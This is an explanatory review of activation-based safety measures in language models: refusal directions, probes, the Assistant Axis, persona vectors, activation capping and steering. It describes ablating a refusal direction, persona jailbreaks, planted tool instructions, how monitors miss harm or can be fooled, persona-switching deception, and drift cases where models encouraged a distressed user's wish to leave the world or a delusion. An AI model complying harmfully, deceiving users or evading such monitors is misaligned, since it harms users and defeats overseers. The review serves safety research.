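# Internal activation and persona-similarity measures as safety indicators for language models

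## What is measured inside a model and what a safety indicator must do

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece it also computes a large set of intermediate numbers. Researchers try to read safety-relevant facts from these numbers: whether a request is harmful, whether the model is about to refuse, and whether it is still acting as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. An *internal measure* is any score computed from these numbers and used as a sign of safe or unsafe behaviour. Researchers hope such measures will reveal problems before they appear in the text, or problems that never appear there. But internal measures can be wrong. A *divergence* occurs when the measure and the model's output lead to different conclusions about safety, and it can be hard to find out which conclusion is mistaken.

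Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the approach in *Representation Engineering* and used it to detect and change concepts such as honesty inside models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) isolated a "refusal direction" in 13 open chat models. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

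### Activations and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, meaning an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in material from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token's vector alone. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, both blocks add their results to the vector and leave what was there in place. The running total is the *residual stream*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for layer *l* as

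h(l) = h(l−1) + F(h(l−1)),

where h is the vector and F stands for whatever the layer computes from it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

An *activation* is the vector at one layer for one token. A model with 36 layers that writes a 200-token reply therefore produces 7,200 activations, and getting a single score from them requires choosing a layer, choosing the tokens and deciding how to combine them. Two groups studying the same property in the same model can get different scores because they made these choices differently. Since the residual stream is a sum, one activation also mixes information about the topic, the grammar and the tone, and perhaps some trace of whether the request was dangerous.

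### Directions, projection and cosine similarity

A *direction* is a vector in the same space as the activations that researchers associate with a property. The usual method is to take two sets of texts that differ in the property, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They subtracted the averages at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, which gave them many candidate directions. They then kept the one that best suppressed refusal when erased and caused refusal when added, with little effect on anything else.

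Subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, so the name given to the resulting direction is a hypothesis about what it encodes. If the harmful requests are also longer, the direction will partly encode length. Models also tend to refuse harmful requests, so the direction may encode either the harm or the coming refusal. Evidence from *steering* (adding a direction to the activations while the model runs) suggests that models encode the two separately.

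Given a direction d and an activation x, there are two common ways to ask how much of d is in x. *Projection* is how far x extends along d:

projection = (x · d) / |d|

The dot product x · d multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and |d| is the length of d. *Cosine similarity* divides by the length of x as well:

cosine similarity = (x · d) / (|x| |d|)

It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on how closely the two vectors point the same way.

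The state (1.5, 2, 0) has length 2.5, and its double, (3, 4, 0), has length 5. Their projections onto the direction (1, 0, 0) are 1.5 and 3, but their cosine similarities with it are both 0.6 (1.5/2.5 and 3/5). A monitor that raises an alarm at a projection of 2 therefore flags only the second state, while no threshold on cosine similarity can separate the two. The two measures can also rank states in opposite orders. The state (2, 0, 0) has a projection of 2 and a cosine similarity of 1, so it is less extreme than (3, 4, 0) by projection but more extreme by cosine similarity. A paper that reports "alignment with a direction" without naming the measure omits information the reader needs.

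How much this matters depends on how much the lengths of activations vary in practice. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured seven models and found fairly steady lengths in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen families, but much larger variation in Gemma. Classifiers they trained on activations rescaled to length one did about as well as those trained on full activations, while classifiers trained on length alone did little better than chance. These results favour cosine similarity, at least for the properties they tested, which were truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Length still mattered when they pushed activations hard toward a direction. Letting it grow by 20% preserved the model's predictions of ordinary text markedly better, with almost no change in the intended effect.

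### Probes and reference personas

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to predict whether a prompt sought help with a cyberattack. The researchers ran labelled prompts through the model and stored the activations from one middle layer. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a set of weights, averages the results over all tokens, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty that grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The weights also form a direction, but training fits it to separate the labels, whereas the recipe above only takes the difference between two averages.

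The details of how a measure averages over tokens have large effects. Averaging dilutes an attack that occupies only a few tokens of a very long prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that probes they trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. One of their remedies is to score a prompt by its most suspicious tokens.

A *persona* is a character or role that the model acts out in its replies, and a *reference persona* is one whose average activation is used for comparison. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built reference personas from 275 roles, including editor, jester and oracle. For each role, they wrote five instructions and paired each with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. A second language model judged whether each reply played the role, and they discarded those that did not. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the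 remaining replies, separating replies that fully played the role from those in which the model still identified as an AI. One role could therefore yield two vectors, and the 275 roles gave between 377 and 463, depending on the model. They also averaged activations for the default Assistant, using replies given with instructions to behave normally or with no instructions. Researchers can then score a new reply by how close its activation is to any of these averages, or by its position on a line between them, such as the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average role to the default Assistant.

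Averaging activations over many questions should cancel most of the subject matter and leave the persona's manner. The activations from a single new reply still include its subject matter. Lu and colleagues found that the main dimensions of their persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary chat replies, depending on the model. Most of the rest is probably content and syntax.

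### The Concept Walk

A score can be computed for each step of the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, rather than once for the whole reply. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* and called the result a Concept Walk. They worked with Qwen 3-4B, a small model, and with playlist requests to a music assistant. They used pairs of safe and unsafe requests to find a "safety direction", which, despite its name, points from safe to unsafe. They then averaged the activations within each reasoning step and computed the cosine similarity between that average and the direction.

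To test whether the reasoning mattered, they replaced a step near the middle with a fluent but faulty one and let the model continue from there. When the request was for a playlist celebrating fascist history, for example, the new step argued that musical taste is subjective. The similarity score stayed shifted for several steps when the model's final decision changed, but moved only briefly and then returned when the decision stayed the same.

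This is a neat demonstration, but the evidence is rather thin. Li and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the answer changed, so the curves accompany a difference already visible in the outputs. The curves do not show how often the score alone would classify a new case correctly. Few unsafe requests survived the filtering. Li and colleagues also selected the direction by its effect on refusal, and they concede that it may partly encode refusal patterns.

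Such a curve is easy to over-interpret, as a related result shows. In *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka (2025) built directions from more than 50,000 labelled sentences of model reasoning. Their direction for "flag prompt as harmful" also scored high during the first tokens of reasoning about safe prompts. They suggest that the model screens every request at the start, but the direction could equally have picked up something common to the openings of reasoning.

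### From scores to alarms

To act on a score, an operator needs a *threshold*, the lowest score that sets off an alarm. *Recall* is the share of unsafe cases that set off the alarm, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of safe cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged. When unsafe cases are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. For example, if 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 harmful requests and raises 999 false alarms.

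Papers often report *AUROC* instead. This is the chance that the measure scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is a convenient summary because it needs no threshold, but this also means it doesn't show how an alarm will perform at a particular threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a probe on an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, reached an AUROC of 0.92 at predicting whether the agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. When Gao set the threshold for a false-alarm limit of 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

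The difficulty arose partly because Gao counted false alarms per task, with ten attempts at each task. If each safe attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Keeping the rate for the whole task at 5% requires a much stricter threshold. Gao calculates that an operator also needs at least 59 independent safe cases before claiming, with 95% confidence, that any threshold keeps false alarms within 5%.

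### Scoring what the model does

All of these figures compare a score with a label for behaviour, which researchers assign in several ways. The crudest method searches a reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues used it, but they noted that it does not detect harmful content, so they added a second score from a safety classifier. Other researchers give the reply to a *judge model*, a language model instructed to rate harm. The usual summary is the *harmful-compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Many papers call this the attack success rate.

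Evaluators disagree widely about how often an attack succeeds. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common evaluators on the same replies from two models under the same attack. A human annotator found harmful compliance in 4.2% of one model's replies and 5.0% of the other's, while the evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The evaluators also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. With an evaluator that rates harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful and 1.3% when only 5s did.

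Some disagreements over whether a reply is harmful are errors, as when a moderation tool flags a refusal because it mentions bombs. Others come from different definitions of harm. One model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which two classifiers flagged for violence and others passed as parody. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts a reply as harmful if it shows intent to comply, even if its malicious code would not run. Wan and colleagues' annotator counted fake news as harmful only if it was plausible enough to do damage. Both rules are defensible, but they will produce different labels.

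Small general-purpose models used as judges can also miss most of the harmful replies. On 596 replies with human labels, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found recall between 0.06 and 0.65 for three such models. A dedicated classifier reached 0.97 but also flagged a fair number of harmless replies. So when an internal measure disagrees with a behaviour score, the internal measure is not necessarily wrong. A person should read the disputed replies before anyone draws a conclusion from them.

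### Three uses, and what each requires

The most modest use of an internal measure is to flag a single exchange. A high score on a request or reply triggers a block, a second check or a human review. Findings by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google runs for this purpose on public versions of Gemini. A developer may also want to flag a training *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved partway through training, because the latest one seems to have moved toward a bad trait. A much more ambitious use is to certify a model by offering the internal measure as evidence that it is safe to release.

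Any of these uses requires prediction on new cases that were not used to build the direction, train the probe or set the threshold. The new cases should also differ in kind from those that were used. Probes trained only on short prompts performed worse on long ones, and people who want to evade a monitor will look for inputs unlike its training data.

A measure should also supply information beyond the text, since otherwise a text classifier would be enough. Gao points out that the activations follow from the model and its input, so anyone with the full input and unlimited computing power could do at least as well without them. Activations can still improve on the text monitors that people actually have, but this needs to be tested case by case. For predicting a small Llama model's refusals of requests absent from the training data, adding activations to a strong text-based monitor raised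 recall from 62% to 71% at the threshold for 5% false alarms. Adding them brought no gain in the test with planted instructions.

Finally, a safety indicator must keep its meaning when the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while updating the underlying model. The false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved in 11 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so the probes still ranked prompts almost exactly as before, and a check on ranking alone would have missed the problem. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts returned the false-positive rate to its target in the nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

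For flagging single exchanges, a changing model is mostly a maintenance problem, and imperfect recall is tolerable if there are other safeguards. Comparing checkpoints is harder because the model changes between measurements, and that change is what is being studied. If training only lengthened the activation vector, for example from (1.5, 2, 0) to (3, 4, 0), its projection onto the trait direction would double even though the vector had not turned toward the trait. Still, a false alarm at this stage only leads to a closer look.

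An indicator can certify that a model is safe only if a low reading means that misbehaviour is absent, including on untested inputs and of kinds nobody has labelled. High recall on a known test set does not establish this. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes were good enough to deploy, say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

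## Closeness to the Assistant persona and harmful replies in conversation

Developers train a chat model to reply as one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. If harmful replies come mostly when the model has slipped into another character, then the distance between its activations and the Assistant's should give some warning of them. Lu and colleagues tested this idea on three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and their results partly supported it. The models rarely gave harmful replies when their activations were close to the Assistant's, but when the activations were far from it, whether the replies were harmful depended on which character the model had adopted.

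### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the several hundred role vectors they had built for each model. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions captured 70% of the variation among roles, which is few for vectors with thousands of entries.

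The first direction was similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lie toward one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans toward the other. Each model has its own activation space, so the researchers compared models by how strongly each role aligned with the direction. These values correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. The models agreed less on later directions. The second runs from swarms and hives to individuals in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic characters in Gemma. On the first direction, the default Assistant lay within 3% of one end of the range, measured as a share of the distance between the two most extreme roles. On the next nine directions, it lay well inside the range.

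The Assistant Axis is the default Assistant's average activation minus the average of the role vectors, counting only vectors from replies that fully played a role. At the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal direction. Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis by subtraction for new models, because a new model's first principal direction may not reflect similarity to the Assistant.

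A high projection onto the axis means that the model's state resembles the Assistant. A low projection is much harder to interpret. It shows that the model has moved away from the Assistant but not which persona it has adopted, because the far end of the axis is an average over angels, demons, pirates and poets.

### Drift during a conversation

Instructions to play a role deliberately move a model away from the Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversation does too, using other language models to play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. The tested models drifted slightly in coding and writing conversations but stayed in the Assistant's range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved far toward the role-playing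 end. This happened in all three tested models, whichever of three other models played the user.

The content of the latest message affected where a reply fell on the axis more than the model's earlier position did. The researchers converted each user message into a vector that summarises its meaning, and used it to predict the next reply's position. The vector accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Replies fell low on the axis after messages that disclosed distress, pressed the model about its own nature or asked for a particular literary voice. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations led to replies high on the axis.

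If the user's last message alone predicts more than half of the variation in the projection, a program that reads only text could recover much of the same information, which slightly weakens the case for using the axis as a monitor.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when it takes on a role. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. Their main model was the small Gemma-3-4B, which replied to emotional messages as itself or as one of four personas, and also wrote stories. The personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added others, some for the persona's manner and some for a state the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. Characters in stories lacked the Assistant core. Strong emotion from the user sometimes triggered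 the immersive state even without an assigned role, and the replies became theatrical. Gemma entered this state at once, whereas a small Llama model entered it gradually over several turns.

Danilov and colleagues regard the immersive state as a feature-level counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. That seems plausible, since both occur in response to emotional users and produce theatrical prose. But their personas were a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, so their results provide evidence about how drift happens and almost none about whether it is dangerous.

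The reassuring result for coding needs more qualification, because fifteen turns is short for a coding agent. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real coding-agent sessions with between 28 and 2,484 user turns. They copied each session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated personal question, and compared the answer with the same model's answer after meaningless filler of equal length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the Assistant's usual manner. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real coding work than after filler. For example, a model that typically said it had no favourite programming language after filler might name Python after real work.

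A preference for Python is harmless, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For one Claude model across all 57 sessions, the average gap ranged from +0.17 with one judge to −0.12 with another. Newer models also differ widely. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 showed a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 showed almost none. Qwen 3 32B was one of the models that had stayed in range in the synthetic coding conversations, but here it showed an average gap of 0.47 and drifted in every session. A model can therefore look steady on the axis in short coding tasks and still change its manner in long ones.

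### Predicting harmful replies from the opening turn

The most important test of the axis was whether a measurement taken before a harmful request predicts the model's response to it. Lu and colleagues combined 275 role instructions with 10 innocuous questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and recorded the model's average projection onto the axis during each opening reply. They then paired each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, which made 1.21 million second turns for one model. For each opening, they calculated the share of the 440 replies that a judge model labelled harmful.

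Openings further from the Assistant led to more harm, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in size. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for:

0.39² ≈ 0.15 and 0.52² ≈ 0.27

The projection therefore accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings in how much harm followed. This is a respectable result for a single number measured before the harmful question was asked, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

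The relationship must be even weaker for flagging individual replies, because the correlation is with a rate over 440 questions, and averaging removes the variation between questions. Suppose that 20% of all replies are harmful and that the rates for different openings have a standard deviation of 0.1. A single reply, scored 1 if harmful and 0 if not, has a standard deviation of 0.4. A correlation of 0.52 with the rates then becomes 0.52 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.13 with single replies. The 2,750 openings also contain only 275 different roles, so they provide less evidence than 2,750 independent openings would.

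Harmful replies were very rare near the Assistant end, but their rates varied widely at the other end, so a straight line describes the pattern poorly. The "angel" and "demon" personas lay about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave harmful replies more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not certain. An alarm triggered by low projections would flag both personas, and in ordinary use it would presumably also flag conversations with novelists and people in distress. A text monitor has an advantage here because it can detect the word "demon" in the instructions.

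The data better support using the axis the other way round, with a high projection as a sign of safety, but the test was an easy one. Without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), these models gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions. In this experiment, only the assigned role pushed them toward harm. The low rate of harm near the Assistant end therefore partly reflects that these models usually refuse plain harmful requests anyway. It doesn't show how they would respond to an attack that leaves the persona in place.

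### Steering and activation capping

A correlation also doesn't show that a lower projection causes harmful replies. An instruction to play a demon could lower the projection and independently make the model more willing to help with ransomware. Changing the projection would then have no effect on that willingness. Steering tests this by changing the activations while keeping the prompt fixed.

Lu and colleagues steered the models on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of the replies were harmful, depending on the model. Steering toward the Assistant reduced this considerably. The models mostly still engaged with the question but redirected it toward something harmless. For example, Llama, playing a violent eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of vandalism. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate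 of harmful replies only slightly. It also made models more likely to give themselves human names and life histories, and strong enough steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical prose.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) independently reproduced the main effect in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Its cosine similarity to the published axis was 0.964, so the direction doesn't depend much on the exact list of roles. They then gave the model 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, together with a jailbreak prompt to play a harmful character. Steering toward the Assistant reduced the share of replies that gave clear and useful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Steering away raised it to 57.7%, a much smaller change, as in the original study.

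Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*, which intervenes only when the projection falls too low. At each chosen layer, it applies the rule

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the rule adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. With v = (1, 0, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (1.5, 2, 0) becomes (2, 2, 0), while (3, 4, 0) stays as it is.

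Capping eight layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama reduced harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, which employs several of the researchers, gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its own summary. Both figures may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds on persona jailbreaks and reported the best one. They also did not report a capping result for Gemma.

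They also replayed some of the conversations in which drift had led to harmful replies, this time with capping. In one, Llama had come to present itself as a distressed user's special companion and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, capped Qwen no longer encouraged a user's belief that they were awakening a conscious AI. These are individual conversations with simulated users, but they extend the result beyond deliberate attacks.

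Together, the steering and capping results make it hard to dismiss the axis as a by-product, because moving along it changes how often the model does harm. But the capping experiment also gives good evidence against using a normal projection to certify that a reply is safe. Capping forces the projection at every capped layer to at least the threshold the researchers had set for a normal reading, yet about 40% of the harmful replies remained. If the rates before capping were in the range above, roughly 26% to 35% of all replies to the jailbreaks would still have been harmful.

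Qwen's projection and behavior also diverged without any intervention. In one conversation, a jailbreak had Qwen play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped. The projection returned to the Assistant's range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs. This was an improvement, since it had consistently answered such questions earlier, but a monitor based on the axis would have indicated a return to the Assistant persona.

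Ding and colleagues report the clearest case of steering failing to restore behaviour. After a coding session, they steered Qwen 3 32B back along the published axis. The projection recovered smoothly as they increased the steering strength, but the judge's score for Assistant-like manner didn't recover, and if anything it moved the wrong way. They tried only one layer and four strengths, including zero, and didn't check whether the text stayed fluent. The score also measures manner rather than harm. So this result doesn't contradict the jailbreak results, but it does show that the projection can recover without the behaviour recovering.

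### Thresholds in other languages

Any alarm or cap on the axis needs a threshold, and Lu and colleagues set theirs using English. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis in each of 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743 over the other 30 languages, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Random variation in the procedure explains little of this difference between languages, since two separate runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili.

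The English threshold didn't transfer to any of the 30 other languages. In each, the model's average default state, with no role assigned and no attack, was already below it. A monitor using this threshold would tend to flag ordinary replies in those languages as departures from the Assistant, and a cap would keep intervening. The shortfall was generally larger in languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of 0.83 between a language's share of web pages and its default projection).

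The reason for the shortfall is less clear. Models are easier to jailbreak in languages with little training text, so the low readings could reflect an Assistant persona that is less firmly established in those languages. They could also arise because activations in Swahili differ from those in English in many ways, some of which happen to lie along the English axis. Resetting the threshold for each language would be enough if the second explanation is right, but it would suppress correct warnings if the persona is in fact weaker. The steering results modestly support the view that the differences between languages matter, since pushing away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful assistance than pushing along the English one. All the prompts were machine translations that no human had checked, which could have introduced further differences.

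### Persona vectors

The problem with the angel and the demon arises because only one pole of the axis has a definite meaning. A *persona vector* defines the other pole as a specific trait, such as "evil". Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises a study by Runjin Chen and colleagues that automated the construction of these vectors for two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The user supplies a trait and a description of it. The system then writes prompts that draw out opposite behaviours, such as evil and non-evil replies, and finds the direction between them by the usual subtraction. Steering with the evil vector led the models to talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts.

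The researchers then tested whether the vectors could predict a trait in a reply before the model wrote it. They paired various questions with system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it. Before the reply began, the projection was already higher on prompts that led to replies showing the trait. This goes further than the Assistant Axis because it predicts a particular kind of misbehaviour.

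However, mixing such different prompts makes prediction easier. A vector could do well just by distinguishing instructions to be evil from instructions to be kind, which anyone can do by reading them. A harder test is to keep the type of system prompt fixed and check whether higher projections still go with worse replies. This is closer to how a monitor would be used in practice, since a model that turns sycophantic halfway through a conversation usually hasn't been told to. Good results on the mixed set don't show how well a vector would perform in that setting.

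The evidence from fine-tuning is stronger, because it includes an intervention. The researchers trained models on datasets that induced bad traits, sometimes unexpectedly. For example, one set of wrong answers to maths problems produced evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The strength of a persona vector can reveal such shifts during training. The researchers also used the vectors to predict shifts before training. They scored real conversations by how much training on them should push a model along a given vector, then trained models on the highest-scoring, lowest-scoring and randomly chosen samples. High-scoring samples produced more of the trait than random ones, and low-scoring samples usually produced less.

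This pattern held even after a language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining samples, such as requests for romantic roleplay, looked harmless to both people and a judge model but activated the sycophancy vector. The internal measure therefore detected something that reading the text had missed, which the researchers confirmed by training on the data and observing the results. This finding applies to choosing training data and doesn't show whether a given reply is safe.

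Vectors for the worst traits can also be hard to build, because the method needs replies that display the trait and a well-trained model may refuse to produce them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, a 2026 audit of two open models, describes a direction that the standard procedure couldn't extract. The researchers recovered it by taking the vector from a related fine-tuned version of the model. An auditor who stopped at the failed extraction might have concluded that the trait was absent.

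### The persona selection model

All of this work assumes that a model's likeness to a character is evidence of how it will behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict a vast body of text, and to do this well it must learn to simulate the people and characters in it. Post-training, which turns the model into a chat assistant, then selects one of these characters and refines it. If this is right, a chat model's behaviour depends largely on the traits of the character it is simulating, so measuring that character should help predict the behaviour.

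The theory offers an explanation of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. Someone who slips security holes into a client's code is probably malicious in other ways too, so training on such code strengthens malicious characters as a whole. The theory also explains why the effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since a helpful person could write it on request.

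Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and used it to steer the same models as they were before post-training. The steered models more often completed sentences about their job as a therapist or consultant would. The axis therefore draws on characters that existed before the Assistant did. *Whether, Not Which*, a 2026 study of how models represent emotion, found that probes detected emotional content equally well before and after post-training. This fits the claim that post-training reuses what is already there, although it is not evidence about harm.

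Some of this support is not fully independent, because Jack Lindsey co-wrote the persona selection model, the Assistant Axis study and the persona vectors study. Marks and colleagues themselves point to a possible bias in the evidence, which is that representations carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would keep finding familiar characters because those are what their tools can detect.

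Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers, and two of their examples matter for persona measures. The first is jailbreaks made of apparent gibberish, which researchers find by automated search. Marks and colleagues doubt that these strings call up a different character. They think the strings exploit faults in the underlying network, so that it still plays the Assistant, but badly. If so, the model could comply with a harmful request while a persona measure reads normal.

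The other example is a thought experiment about deception. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, and a direction for dishonesty might detect that. But it could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so the system as a whole deceives the user although no character in it is lying. A measure of dishonest traits would miss this deception. A measure of which persona is active might detect the switch, if someone was looking for it and knew why it mattered.

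Critics of relying on personas for safety raise a broader objection about much more capable systems. Pre-training text depicts real people and fictional characters, but it contains no record of how a superintelligent system thinks. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems with checkable answers. Once those attempts go beyond what any human author could have written, the parts of the network that imitate people may contribute less to success, and training will favour new mechanisms that aren't part of any character. The system might still sound like the Assistant while something else increasingly determines what it does, in which case its measured closeness to the Assistant would reflect only how it sounds.

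One reply is that capability grows gradually, so traits that training has reinforced all along should persist, particularly if developers keep alternating problem-solving with training on character. Another is that developers can supply the examples missing from the training text by writing fiction about benevolent superintelligences. Critics answer that such fiction contains only what its human authors could think of. A more modest reply is that personas need only remain a good guide up to the level of human researchers, who do appear in the training text. Systems at that level could then help with the harder problem of superintelligence.

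Marks and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they expect more post-training to create more opportunities for behaviour that comes from no persona. But they also note that developers scaled up post-training a great deal during 2025 and that the theory didn't seem to become a worse guide. The Assistant Axis study can't confirm this impression, because Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and none with reasoning training (they switched off Qwen's thinking mode). Settling the point would require repeating the test with 2,750 openings on successive versions of a model as reinforcement learning proceeds, to see whether the correlation holds.

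## Steering experiments with persona and refusal directions

Steering along the Assistant Axis changed how often models gave harmful replies, so the axis has some causal influence on behaviour. A monitor needs readings on the axis to correlate with behaviour when nobody intervenes on the model, which the steering result doesn't establish. A direction can have a strong effect when researchers steer along it but vary so little in ordinary use that a reading barely helps predict the next reply.

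Failed steering is also hard to interpret. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering works unevenly and proposes that success depends on how clearly the direction's two sets of source activations are separated. A vector may therefore fail because its examples were poor, even if the model uses the property the vector is meant to represent.

### User personas and the refusal direction

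In *Who's asking?*, an early study of personas and refusal, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used yes-or-no questions to build vectors for user traits such as "selfish" and "altruistic". They added or subtracted each vector while Llama 2 13B processed 100 indirectly worded harmful requests. Without steering, the model began to answer 39% of them. Subtracting the "selfish" vector raised this to 52%, while subtracting a refusal vector raised it only to about 42%. Describing the user in words had weaker effects. Most descriptions of an antisocial user made the model refuse more, but "curious" was the only favourable description that clearly made it answer more.

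The vectors whose subtraction most increased the answering of harmful requests tended to have the highest cosine similarity with the refusal vector. The similarity was 0.88 for "selfish" and 0.76 for "power-seeking", compared with an average of 0.59. One could therefore have guessed from the similarities which subtractions would weaken refusal, before testing them on harmful requests.

These similarities are probably inflated, because the vectors came from questions in a shared format. The researchers found that vectors built to favour the answer "Yes" resembled one another whatever their subject. Similarity to refusal also can't fully explain steering's effect, since the "selfish" vector had a larger effect than the refusal vector. When the researchers used the model to describe its own steered activations, the descriptions attributed more innocent motives to the user. Steering may therefore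 have changed how the model interpreted the request as well as whether it refused.

### The same persona, prompted and steered

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested whether a persona is equally dangerous when a prompt describes it and when researchers steer the model toward it. (This is a different group from the one behind the Concept Walk.) They built 25 personas from five standard personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Ten personas set a single trait high or low, ten combined several traits, four portrayed callous or manipulative characters, and one was neutral.

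They gave each persona to four open models in two kinds of prompt: a description of about 50 words, and the same description followed by five harmless example exchanges. They also steered the models toward the 24 non-neutral personas. They built a vector for each trait by the usual subtraction, from 200 matched pairs of high-trait and low-trait sentences, and scaled it to length one. At eight layers, they then applied the rule

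h ← h + α · Σ dₜvₜ

where vₜ is the vector for trait t, dₜ is +1 for a high trait and −1 for a low one, and α sets the strength, which was 1 in the main experiment. The test questions were about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, and a safety classifier labelled the replies. Counting each combination of model, persona, method, area and run as one condition gives 4,800 prompted and 768 steered conditions, or 5,568 in all.

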